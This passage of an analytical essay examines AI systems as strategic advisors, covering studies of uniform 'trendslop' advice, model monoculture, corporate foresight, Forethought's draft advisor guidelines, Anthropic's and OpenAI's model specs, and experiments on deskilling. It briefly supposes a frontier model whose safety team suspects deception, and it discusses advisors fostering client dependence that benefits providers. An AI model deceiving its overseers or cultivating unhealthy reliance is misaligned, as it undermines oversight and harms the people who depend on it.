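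Agreement between AI and experts does not show that either has good judgment. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites a 52% correlation between language models' and venture capitalists' ratings of startup pitches, and points out that this does not show whether either is correct.

### When rivals ask the same models

A company usually has to do something its competitors don't to earn unusually high profits. If three grocery chains in one region ask an AI advisor about delivery and it tells them all to open pickup points in the suburbs, the advice is sensible but gives none of them an advantage.

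Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina tested how uniform such advice is and published the results in Harvard Business Review in March 2026. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, they gave seven leading models seven common strategic dilemmas and asked them to choose a side in each. One dilemma was whether a company should offer something distinctive or compete on low cost, and another was whether it should automate jobs or use technology to help the people doing them. The researchers also varied the wording of the question and the kind of company, from startup to conglomerate. Rogelberg's *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (2026) puts the total at 15,000 simulations.

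Nearly all the models favored distinctiveness over low cost, helping workers over automating their jobs, and the long term over the short term, even where short-term measures might decide whether a company survived. Their choices should have varied if they had been responding to each company's circumstances. They differed noticeably only on whether to explore new ideas or exploit existing strengths, with ChatGPT tending toward exploration. When the models didn't have to choose, they often recommended both options at once. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced these biases only modestly.

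The researchers call this "trendslop." They blame the text that models learn from, in which words like "differentiation" and "collaboration" have positive associations and "commodification" does not. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Levina compares the models to a new MBA or junior consultant who repeats what is popular.

Human consultants follow fashions too, and the reported results compare the models only with one another, so they don't show whether models do this more than consultants. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study could not measure how often the popular choice was wrong, although the same choice is unlikely to suit every startup and every conglomerate. The researchers also supplied both options in each dilemma, so they did not test how models frame a problem themselves.

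A pilot replication, *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, found that circumstances mattered more. It covered 240 runs on four dilemmas with two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Details about a specific organization could completely reverse GPT-4o's recommendation. The pilot also casts doubt on a remedy that Romasanta and colleagues suggest, telling a model to argue for the unfashionable option. When directly instructed to do this, Claude failed to comply 75% of the time and GPT-4o 27.5% of the time.

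It is unclear whether better models, or a mix of models from different companies, would solve the problem. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that more recent models could produce more varied ideas for new products, and that pooling ideas from several companies' models increased the variety. As the number of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, their range became almost as wide as that of people's ideas.

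*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a conflicting result. The researchers gave seven models 64 financial-market scenarios and set aside trading that simply corrected a gap between an asset's price and its underlying value. In the remaining trading, more capable models behaved more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The conflict may come from the tasks, since models had to produce many ideas in the other study and make a single decision in this one. A company that asks an AI for a thousand ideas may get a wide range, but when it asks which one to pursue, it may get the same answer as its rivals.

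Models also have trouble differing from each other on purpose. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 16 language models on prompts such as "name a city," with a reward for not matching a partner's answer. Pairs of people matched 3.5% of the time. Copies of the same model matched 27% of the time, even though their written reasoning often correctly noted the need for an obscure answer. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did, but still more often than people. Telling a model to list many answers and pick one at random reduced matching. Two grocery chains face the same problem when each wants to open a pickup point where the other won't.

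Evidence on framing itself is thinner. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give highly similar answers to open-ended questions, which are closer to the question of what a company's real problem is. The most useful clue comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), which studied entries in data science contests on Kaggle. AI assistants appeared to standardize the style and details of the code, which contestants left to the model, while the overall approaches, which contestants chose themselves, stayed diverse. The paper warns that the approaches could converge too if people delegated them.

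This gives the grocery chain a reason to decide for itself what delivery should achieve, even if it leaves all the cost estimates to an advisor. Judgment-building advice would not guarantee originality, though, because an advisor that asks every chain the same opening questions could still lead them all to frame the problem the same way, although it would take longer.

Shared advice can also hurt people other than the clients. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that society can be worse off when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than what each used before. This happens because they all make the same mistakes. If one chain wrongly closes its rural stores, shoppers can go to another, but not if every chain has closed its stores on the same advice.

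Markets can correct some of this. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market run by AI agents, in which prices and capacity responded to their choices. Agreement among the agents was extreme on the first day, but whether it lasted depended on how the market worked. Neshenko and Ryall are less optimistic. In their theoretical paper, which Csaszar and colleagues summarize, competing AI systems can settle into a stable pattern in which innovation stops, and people have to restart it with new ideas.

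### What organizational foresight is worth

All this matters to a company mainly if foresight improves its results. De Geus's article opens with a survey by Shell's planners of 30 companies that had been in business for more than 75 years, according to *Other publications*, a list on his website. The planners were most impressed by how well these companies adapted to their surroundings. But the survey could not have included a company that adapted just as eagerly and went bankrupt after 20 years.

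In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) instead followed companies forward in time. In fall 2008 they invited 467 European multinationals to take a survey, and 83 gave usable answers. A manager at each company answered 35 questions about its foresight practices, such as whether it often challenged its basic assumptions, and 10 about how complex and changeable its environment was. Rohrbeck and Kum called a company "vigilant" if its practices matched its need for foresight, "vulnerable" if they fell one level short, "in danger" if they fell further short, and "neurotic" if it had more foresight than it needed.

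Seven years later, the vigilant companies averaged 16% profitability, compared with 12% overall. Vulnerable and neurotic companies were at about 10%, and those in danger at about 9%. When companies were ranked within their industries, vigilant ones made up 63% of the most profitable fifth and 24% of the least profitable. Their market value had grown an average of 75%, compared with 25% for the whole sample.

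These are large differences, but they do not show that foresight caused them. One problem is missing companies. Rohrbeck and Kum found profit figures for only 70 of the 83, and any company that had gone bankrupt by 2015 had no profits to report. Suppose foresight leads ten companies to make bold bets, after which five prosper and five disappear. A study of the survivors would conclude that foresight pays, even if someone who had invested in all ten lost money. The bias could also run the other way. If it was mostly badly prepared companies that disappeared, the study understates the value of foresight. (The market-value comparison covers only 42 companies, because the other 28 were not publicly listed.)

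Good management could also produce both foresight and profits. Rohrbeck and Kum checked whether the prepared companies had been doing well all along, and found that in 2008 the top performers were less prepared than the bottom ones. This makes it unlikely that companies had foresight because they could afford it. But some may have had a bad year in the financial crisis, started preparing because of it and then recovered, as companies often do after an unusually bad year. Recovery alone would bring them back to average, not to the top of their industry. A capable new chief executive, however, could both set up a foresight team and fix the business in unrelated ways.

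The group of vigilant companies was also small. Rohrbeck and Kum report that 40% of them moved up a performance group between 2008 and 2015, compared with 9% of the other companies. One vigilant company, or 5%, moved down, which implies that there were only about 20. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any difference above 15% as significant, a rule of thumb that does not account for how easily chance can produce such a difference in a group that size.

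Rohrbeck and Kum also looked for signs of how foresight might have helped. One struggling chemical supplier had failed to anticipate that its main product, graphite electrodes, would become a commodity. One automaker had set up scouting teams and integrated them with its strategy and product development, then launched successful models for young drivers. These examples make the causal claim more plausible, but they were chosen from companies that already fit the expected pattern.

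Even if foresight improves a company's results, the study does not show how much of it must come from the company's own people. An AI advisor could do some of what the survey counted, such as scanning the technological and political environment. But Rohrbeck and Kum scored each company by the weakest of three abilities: noticing change, working out what it means and trying out a response. By that standard, an advisor that reads every market report would not make the grocery chain vigilant if nobody there could respond to a warning by running a trial at two stores.

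More foresight was not always better, either. The "neurotic" companies had the worst market results of any group, losing 6% of their value on average. There were few of them, but their results are a reason for an organization to ask how much foresight it needs before paying to build it.

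## The case for letting the stakes and the client decide

The poor results of Rohrbeck and Kum's "neurotic" companies are weak evidence that an organization can put too much effort into developing its own judgment as well as too little. This is one reason not to make either direct answers or judgment-building advice the general rule. An advisor could instead answer most questions directly, and have the client work through the reasoning only when a decision is important enough or the client wants to learn.

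If a manager at the grocery chain asks which of two van leases costs less, the advisor should name the cheaper one. If the manager asks it to tidy the wording of a five-year exclusive contract with the platform, it should do that too, but also point out how much is at stake. Schein also combined the two styles, but he started with questions and gave answers when clients needed them.

### Forethought's draft instructions

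Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a research note from April 2026, gives a detailed version of this view. It proposes wording that AI companies could add to the documents that describe how their models should behave. The author spent "a couple of days" on this first attempt and calls the conclusions very tentative.

The draft describes the AI as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker." The AI will often need to ask clarifying questions before giving advice, but it should give a recommendation if the user wants one and it has enough context.

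The AI has more reason to question how the user has framed a decision when the stakes are higher and the user's view seems narrower. Users often present a choice as yes or no when there are other options, such as a trial or a delay to get more information. The AI can mention biases, preferably as ones anyone in the user's position might have. If the stakes are unusually high, it can ask whether the user should decide quickly, alone or with only the information at hand.

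Forethought also wants the AI to show restraint. It should not reframe a question if it expects the user to find this frustrating, and a good check is whether the user would thank it for the reframing, now or in hindsight. If the AI disagrees with the user, it should give its view and the reason, then move on. It should still help, unless the request is harmful, because the decision belongs to the user.

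These instructions can conflict. Krafton's chief executive, for example, would probably have found questions about ChatGPT's plan frustrating at the time but been glad of them after losing in court. The draft gives the AI reasons both to hold back and to speak up. The high stakes favor speaking up, but the AI would have to recognize this while talking to someone who wanted a plan.

### Four test scenarios

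The author wrote four requests for advice, described a good response to each, and compared it with what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produced.

In one scenario, the chief executive of a leading AI company must decide whether to stop making its models more capable. The safety team has found worrying behavior in the latest model but cannot prove that the model is deceptive. Two competitors are rumored to be close behind and are not pausing. Forethought wanted the AI to suggest options between pausing and continuing, such as a 90-day pause with conditions for resuming, to question the rumor, and to ask what evidence would ever make the executive pause. The author rated the actual responses "fairly bad." They mostly analyzed the competition in detail and recommended what to do, and rarely questioned the process or mentioned biases.

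In another request, a senior executive at OpenAI was about to enter a meeting where four teams would ask for more computing power. In this scenario, AI already does most of the company's mental work, so allocating computing power is much like allocating staff. The author wanted the AI to ask whether having teams lobby for it was a good way to decide this. Instead, the models gave detailed, opinionated analyses, and the attached planning document seemed to have distracted them.

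The author continued this conversation to show what should happen when a client declines to slow down. The executive says there is no time for a longer process, so the AI recommends a larger share for the alignment team, which works on making AI behave as intended, and says it is partly thinking of the benefit to society. The executive dismisses the team's concerns and asks how to present a minimal allocation, and the AI disagrees on one point before helping.

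The other two scenarios involved lower stakes or a less obvious problem. An aide to a US senator asked which two or three of about a dozen health bills to prioritize. The senator wanted bills that could pass and would be popular at home. The author hoped the AI would answer that question and separately mention that a pandemic preparedness bill could do a lot of good. The bill's impact came up in a couple of the models' responses, but only in passing. In the other scenario, a product manager at the British bank Monzo wanted ideas for a new career. The author thought the responses were acceptable but should have covered why the manager wanted to leave.

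One person wrote the requests, the ideal responses and the verdicts, without a scoring system or a second judge. Newer models have also come out since April. The test is therefore weak evidence about how AI advisors behave now, though it illustrates how an answer can be thorough and still miss the client's main problem.

The ideal responses also reflect the author's views about what matters. A client who pays for business advice might reasonably object when an advisor gives weight to society's interests, even if it does so openly. The author recognizes that this could seem preachy.

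Questioning a client's process doesn't necessarily build the client's judgment. Postponing a meeting may help a chief executive make a better decision this week without preparing them any better for the next one. They would have a standard to use again if they decided in advance what evidence would justify a pause.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, says that Claude should not foster excessive reliance on itself if this isn't in a person's genuine interest. Under this standard, reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude in that way. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably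 infer that dependence is bad for them.

Anthropic also wants Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview." If a user wants to fix a software bug in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way.

Askell and colleagues also warn about "problematic forms of complacency and dependence." They accept that people depend on sources they can't check, as they already do with doctors and encyclopedias, provided that the source is reliable and people's trust in it responds to how reliable it is. Suppose an update would make the advisor's delivery cost estimates 20% too low. If the grocery chain's finance director would trust them just as much afterward, that trust is unhealthy even before the update, while the estimates are still good.

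OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values, because instructions won't cover every situation. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves."

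This is closer to judgment-building than OpenAI's earlier wording was. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to maximize users' autonomy, mainly their freedom to use and customize the tool as they liked. To avoid paternalism, OpenAI made as many instructions as it could into defaults that users can override. It added a section on reliance in October 2025, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe this as discouraging isolation and emotional reliance, which are different problems from a planning team losing its ability to forecast demand.

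The new Spec also covers what users might want on reflection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the person think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what the person will decide as the person's decision. OpenAI is concerned that a model which privately works out what people "really" want would replace their judgment with its own.

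Anthropic and OpenAI therefore use the idea of reflection a little differently. Anthropic uses it to separate good reliance from bad and lets Claude infer which is which. OpenAI uses it as a reason to raise the question with the user, and is more explicit that the user has to settle it. If an executive once mentioned wanting to get better at planning but now asks only for finished answers, Claude might start explaining its reasoning more fully, while OpenAI's model might ask whether the executive still wants to learn. The difference could be small in practice, because Anthropic also tells Claude not to be paternalistic or assume too much about what users "really" want.

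Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new Spec's examples because their answers are obvious, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. Most people can see why someone might regret an angry email, but it is much harder to predict whether a busy executive will regret never having learned to estimate delivery costs.

Both documents describe goals that the models do not always meet. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not match its constitution. OpenAI has said that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

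### Would the client endorse the reliance?

Satisfaction is not enough to meet Anthropic's test. The grocery chain's managers may be delighted with an advisor that saves them ten hours a week and still not know what they are giving up. To apply the test, they would have to identify which skill they are likely to lose and what they would do if they suddenly needed it, then ask whether they would still choose the arrangement.

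Different clients can reasonably reach different conclusions. A chain that sees delivery as a minor convenience might be happy never to understand delivery costs, while one that expects half its growth to come from delivery might decide that two of its managers must always be able to work out those costs themselves. This is a strength of the test, since neither direct answers nor judgment-building advice would suit both chains.

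The test becomes less reliable the longer the client waits, because planners who can no longer recognize a bad forecast will underestimate what they have lost. It makes sense to apply the test before the client starts relying on the advisor, while the people who have the skill can still explain why it is useful.

Nobody can observe what a person would endorse after ideal reflection. An advisor has to guess from a few conversations, and a client's own answer may depend on how busy the week has been. The chain could at least write its choice down, which would make it easier to challenge, and review it every year. For example, it could write, "We will rely on the advisor for route costs but not for deciding which towns to serve."

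### A break-even rule

A simple calculation can suggest when a client's judgment is worth building. Let V be the value of getting a decision right instead of wrong. Let q be the share of decisions in which the client must judge alone or catch the advisor's mistake, for example because the advisor is unavailable or has missed something only the staff know.

In those cases, a client who regularly exercises their own judgment is more likely to be right than one who doesn't. If practice raises the chance of being right from 50% to 65%, the difference, d, is 0.15. In the remaining cases, the advisor is right and the client follows its advice, so practice makes no difference.

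The expected benefit of practice is therefore q × d × V per decision. If building judgment costs c per decision, it pays when

q × d × V > c

or, equivalently, when V is greater than c / (q × d).

The following figures for the grocery chain are invented. Working through a decision for an afternoon takes 24 hours of the managers' combined time, so at $50 an hour, c is $1,200. If q is 5% and d is 0.15, practice improves the chance of a right decision by 0.75 percentage points on average. Dividing $1,200 by 0.0075 gives a threshold of $160,000. Below that, the managers should take the answer.

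If a better advisor lowers q to 1%, the threshold rises to $800,000. So as advisors improve, clients should build judgment for fewer, larger decisions. This assumes that d stays the same. If the remaining mistakes are also harder to spot, d will fall and the threshold will rise further.

Suppose that getting the delivery decision wrong would cost the chain $4 million. That is 25 times the threshold when q is 5%, and five times the threshold when q is 1%, so the afternoon looks like a bargain. But the decision comes up only about once in ten years. If staying in practice takes one afternoon a year, the cost for each delivery decision is $12,000:

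| Share of decisions where the client's judgment is needed (q) | Threshold with one afternoon ($1,200) | Threshold with ten afternoons ($12,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $160,000 | $1.6 million |
| 1% | $800,000 | $8 million |

The $4 million decision exceeds every threshold except the last, where the advisor is very reliable and the chain would do better to let this skill lapse. Supporters of direct answers are right that the case for training is weaker when a decision is rare, but here the high stakes can make up for that if the advisor is less reliable.

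The result is different for framing, because a client has to decide what delivery is for whether or not the advisor makes a mistake, so q is close to 100%. If d is still 0.15, the threshold for one afternoon is only $8,000. Even a client that buys all its forecasts could justify spending an afternoon on what it wants to achieve.

### What the rule leaves out

The same skill often helps with more than one decision. Suppose the chain renews twelve store leases a year and a good decision on each is worth $50,000. With q at 5%, the expected benefit of practice is $375 per lease, so an advisor that applied the rule to each lease separately would never recommend a $1,200 afternoon of practice. But if one afternoon prepared the managers for all twelve leases, its expected benefit would be $4,500. A client should apply the rule to skills as well as to individual decisions, or it may lose a valuable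 skill through choices that each looked sensible.

The rule also counts only the client's own losses. When rival chains all follow the same bad advice, shoppers are harmed too, but no single chain would include that harm in V, so each would build less judgment than is best for society. Even for one chain, an average can hide the risk of a loss large enough to bankrupt it.

The rule also favors building judgment by assuming that practiced managers never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Vaccaro and colleagues' results on people working with an AI that outperforms them make this assumption doubtful. With q at 5%, the gain from practice disappears if the managers' new confidence makes them wrongly override the advisor in 0.8% of the cases where it is right. Beyond that point, building judgment loses money however large the decision is. This is a serious problem for the rule because small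 differences in how often people override good advice are hard to detect. A client can reduce the problem by practicing on past decisions, where overriding the advisor does no harm.

### When clients misjudge the stakes

The stakes can determine how an advisor helps only if someone knows what they are. A purchasing department that sees a five-year exclusive contract as a routine renewal will describe it that way to the advisor. Clients often learn how much a decision matters by framing it well, and they would miss help with that framing if they asked for a quick answer.

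An advisor with access to the company's files could notice the length of the contract and the share of orders it covers, and might recognize the stakes before the purchasing department did. An advisor that sees only the question "can you make this clause clearer?" has much less information. Forethought's note judged that the models responded badly even though they had all the information they needed to see that the stakes were high.

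The other numbers are also uncertain. If q could be anywhere from 1% to 10% and d from 0.05 to 0.25, the threshold for a $1,200 afternoon ranges from $48,000 to $2.4 million. The rule then gives a clear answer for a $10,000 decision and a $10 million one, but not for most of those in between. Executives' guesses may also be biased. For example, those in Charter's survey who trusted AI over their own judgment may set q too low.

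An organization could reduce this problem by choosing warning signs in advance, such as any contract longer than three years or any decision that would close a store. Some important decisions would show none of these signs, but nobody would have to estimate q when short of time.

### When the person who consents does not bear the loss

Anthropic states the endorsement test for a person, and in a personal matter the person who relies on the AI usually bears the consequences. In an organization, one person often relies on the AI while others bear the consequences. Suppose that if delivery failed, it would cost the chain's chief executive an $80,000 bonus and the chain $4 million. With q at 5%, the threshold is $160,000, so the executive's stake is half the threshold and the chain's is 25 times the threshold. The executive could reflect carefully, honestly endorse relying on direct answers,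 and still make a bad choice for the chain.

Junior staff may lose even more. A senior manager who has the advisor produce every forecast already knows how to forecast, so he or she has little to lose personally. A new analyst would have learned by doing that work, and probably wasn't consulted about giving it to the advisor.

This is a reason for the board, or whoever will answer for the organization's long-term results, to set the policy on reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both make that possible. Anthropic lets a company that builds a product on Claude restrict what its users can change. OpenAI gave developers' instructions priority over users' in 2025, and Newsroom America reports that users still direct the model within limits that developers set. If the chain's board wanted managers to write down their own estimates first, it could build that requirement into the chain's advisor,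 though an executive in a hurry could still avoid it by asking a general chatbot on a phone.

### When the provider profits from dependence

AI companies often charge by how much text a model reads and writes. For example, Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists one OpenAI model at $1 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $5 per million output tokens. A client who can no longer plan without the advisor will keep paying, and management consultants can gain in the same way from clients who need them again.

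Payment by usage does not always favor direct answers in the short run, since a long series of questions uses more text than a two-line recommendation. Providers also compete, and a client that sees its own managers improving may prefer the advisor that helped them. But over several years, a provider generally earns more from clients that keep coming back than from clients that learn to manage alone.

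Askell and colleagues recognize the danger that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, and they write that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. They also describe Claude as "central to Anthropic's commercial success." Anthropic therefore earns money when clients rely on Claude and also trains Claude to judge whether that reliance is acceptable.

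Even a well-meaning provider could encourage dependence, because clients notice some mistakes much sooner than others. An executive who only wanted an answer will complain that day if the advisor insists on teaching. But if the advisor gives answers for three years to a planning team that would have preferred to keep its skills, everyone may be satisfied the whole time. A provider that used client satisfaction to improve its advisor would correct the first mistake and reinforce the second.

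## Whether taking advice weakens the client's own skill

Supporters of judgment-building advice think clients who take direct answers will probably lose some of their own skill and notice too late. Supporters of direct answers can reply that the loss is speculative, or that it matters no more than forgetting how to use a slide rule. Experiments can help settle this disagreement, unlike most of the dispute so far.

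Nobody seems to have measured executives' strategic judgment before and after years of AI advice. The closest evidence comes from studies of accountants, doctors, consultants, programmers, students and people paid to solve problems online. It shows fairly clearly that people can learn less when AI does the part of a task that would have taught them something. There is much less evidence that people lose skills they already had.

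### A theory from accounting

In the 1980s, large accounting firms were enthusiastic about expert systems, programs meant to make specialists' knowledge available to the whole staff. About a decade later, nearly all of them had given up on these systems. In 1998, the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance to explain why. The theory also predicted what would happen to professionals who did rely on such systems.

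Arnold and Sutton used "reliance" to mean making a system's methods and output part of one's own decision. They argued that inexperienced people rely on a system the most, while experienced people do so mainly when a task is complex, they know the system well, and it works through the problem much as they would. An expert who relies on a system with similar expertise should make better decisions, because the expert can work with it as with a colleague, but a novice who relies on the same system risks making worse ones.

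The long-term predictions are gloomier. Arnold and Sutton expected auditors who kept using a decision aid to become less able to do the work themselves. They also thought that if a whole profession used such aids for long enough, its knowledge would stop advancing.

Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) review the research since then in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*. They count both experts' loss of skill through lack of practice and novices' failure to learn as deskilling. Most of the evidence they found concerns novices, because experts' decline takes years to observe.

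In a 2008 experiment by McCall and colleagues, some management accountants learned with a computerized knowledge system and others by searching printed materials. The group with the system did better on projects while learning. Several weeks later, when neither group could look anything up, the group that had used the system remembered less and performed worse.

A study by Dowling and colleagues from the same year is closer to ordinary working life. Auditors with a few years' experience, from several firms, had to identify by hand what could go wrong in an audit. Those whose firms used software that tightly controlled each step did significantly worse than those whose firms used looser software. But the auditors were not randomly assigned to firms, and firms that buy restrictive software may also hire or train people differently.

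Sutton and colleagues also cite interviews in which senior auditors complained that their juniors knew less than juniors used to. This is weak evidence, because senior people in most professions probably say the same whatever software they use. Another study offers stronger evidence, since its novice auditors readily admitted they didn't really understand what they were doing with the system. Sutton and Arnold conclude that their own theory has held up well. That seems fair for novices, but for experts they rely heavily on a single case.

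### Accountants who forgot a task

The case comes from a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. The firm used software to automate its clients' fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of buildings and machines as they age. This work is complicated in the firm's country because the figures for the tax authorities can differ from those in a company's accounts, and there is little official guidance on reconciling them. Accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

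After seven years the firm dropped the software to simplify its IT systems. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that experienced accountants then struggled to do the work by hand. One, who had been at the firm for 15 years, described feeling unsure how to do it. The accountants had to relearn it slowly on the job.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the accountants' loss of skill as a vicious circle. The more the accountants relied on the software, the more they assumed all was well. They paid less attention to what it was doing, made less effort to keep up their own competence and checked its output less carefully. This left them less able to manage without it, which gave them more reason to rely on it. The loss can stay hidden from staff and managers as long as the software works. One accountant said that with automation you don't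 start to "contemplate the deep origin of things."

This is true deskilling. It also differs from forgetting how to use a slide rule, because the accountants remained responsible for the results. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that letting obsolete skills go is part of benefiting from technology, but it becomes a problem when people are still responsible for work they no longer understand.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, some of whom worked for the software's supplier or a trade association. Nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived, so the size of the loss depends on what they remembered. The researchers found the problem by chance during a broader study of automation and then focused on it. They probably would not have made a case study of a firm whose staff had coped easily. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila,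 Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper, describes the same discontinued software. Sutton and colleagues cite this same case, so the papers together provide evidence from only one firm.

A second example comes from medicine. In a 2025 study of colonoscopy at several medical centers, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues found signs that doctors who had begun using AI routinely became worse at detecting disease without it. These were trained specialists doing their normal work, which makes the result more worrying than a loss in a laboratory exercise. But the study was observational, so some other change over the same period, such as a different mix of patients, could explain part or all of the decline.

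### What happened when researchers took the AI away

Randomized trials can rule out explanations like that one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of withdrawal tests on generative AI, three trials with 1,222 American adults.

In the first, everyone received 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

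The second trial also used fractions, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test. These are the results on the final three problems:

| Trial | People analyzed | Solved after AI use | Solved by control group | Skipped after AI use | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
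| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The true gap in the first trial is probably smaller than 17 points. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members.

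Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second trial by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions it had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI. The gap shrank to 6 points, which is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance.

Lost persistence could explain at most about half of the gap in problems solved. In all three trials, the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap, so about half of the gap would remain even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped.

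Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, which makes working alone feel harder. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the trials did not test them directly.

"Deskilling" is a misleading word for these results, because people don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. The control group spent those ten minutes practicing and saw the correct solution after each mistake. Much of the gap probably comes from the practice that the AI group missed, along with some loss of effort. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the effect might have gone by the next morning or might build up over months of use.

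### Asking for answers and asking for hints

The most interesting result for choosing between ways of advising comes from the second trial, where Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%.

This is weaker support for judgment-building advice than it looks, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. The 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group. Neither group had any help, so AI cannot explain the difference. The people who ignored the AI were probably better at fractions or more determined to do them, and those who asked for answers may have been less skilled or less determined.

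The groups had scored about the same on the initial test, which is evidence against a large difference in ability. But the test had only three easy fraction problems, so it was a rough measure of ability and a poor guide to how hard someone would work on a difficult problem. To find out whether hints protect people's skills, researchers would have to assign some people to get hints and others to get answers.

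### Consultants and programmers learning something new

Most people already know some arithmetic. Two other trials gave professionals work that was new to them, so those trials test for a failure to learn.

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a well-known strategy consulting firm. In spring 2024, consultants without much technical background attempted data science tasks such as cleaning customer records with Python code and building a model to predict soccer results. Half had GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. The others were trained to use Google and the websites where programmers look for help. The analysis covers the 487 people who finished both of their assigned tasks.

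The consultants who used AI scored 49 percentage points higher on the coding task than those who didn't, 20 points higher on a statistics task and 18 points higher on the prediction task. On coding, they did nearly as well as BCG's own data scientists. Afterward everyone answered five technical questions without AI, and the two groups of consultants did about equally well.

The consultants who used AI completed much more of the work than the others but learned neither more nor less from it. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes a person stronger only while they wear it. The test of what the consultants learned was crude, though. It had only five questions, including one about the chance of getting three heads in a row, and a consultant could have learned something useful about cleaning data that none of them covered.

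A defender of direct answers could cite this trial as support. The consultants did work they otherwise couldn't have done, and lost no measurable knowledge. A company that needs a data set cleaned once has little reason to want its consultants to become programmers. But a manager who sees a good result may wrongly assume that the consultant could repeat it without AI. The consultants who used AI also became more optimistic about its abilities, and rated it 5 to 10 points more likely than the others did to solve problems it could not solve.

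Programmers who used an AI assistant in a January 2026 trial learned less than those who coded by hand. Shen and Tamkin, whose results Anthropic published, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two features with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. On a quiz taken without AI a few minutes later, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

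The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI had made more mistakes with Trio, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing these mistakes taught them how to find others. If they are right, using AI to spare new employees the frustrating part of a job may also keep them from learning what that part teaches.

As with fractions, how much people learned varied with how they used the assistant. Four engineers who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, and were faster than everyone except those who delegated everything. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are far too small to rank the habits, and the engineers had again chosen their own. The results do show that a person can have AI produce the work and still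 understand it.

### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They allowed some students, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. The rest could use the web and the college library's site. Supervisors watched both groups.

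Everyone then took a short test without help. Students who had not been allowed AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and those who had been allowed it scored 6.7 points higher. On another unaided test about a week later, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead, about three quarters of the original lead. The AI group also wrote clearer and more relevant essays in the second session, when nobody had AI.

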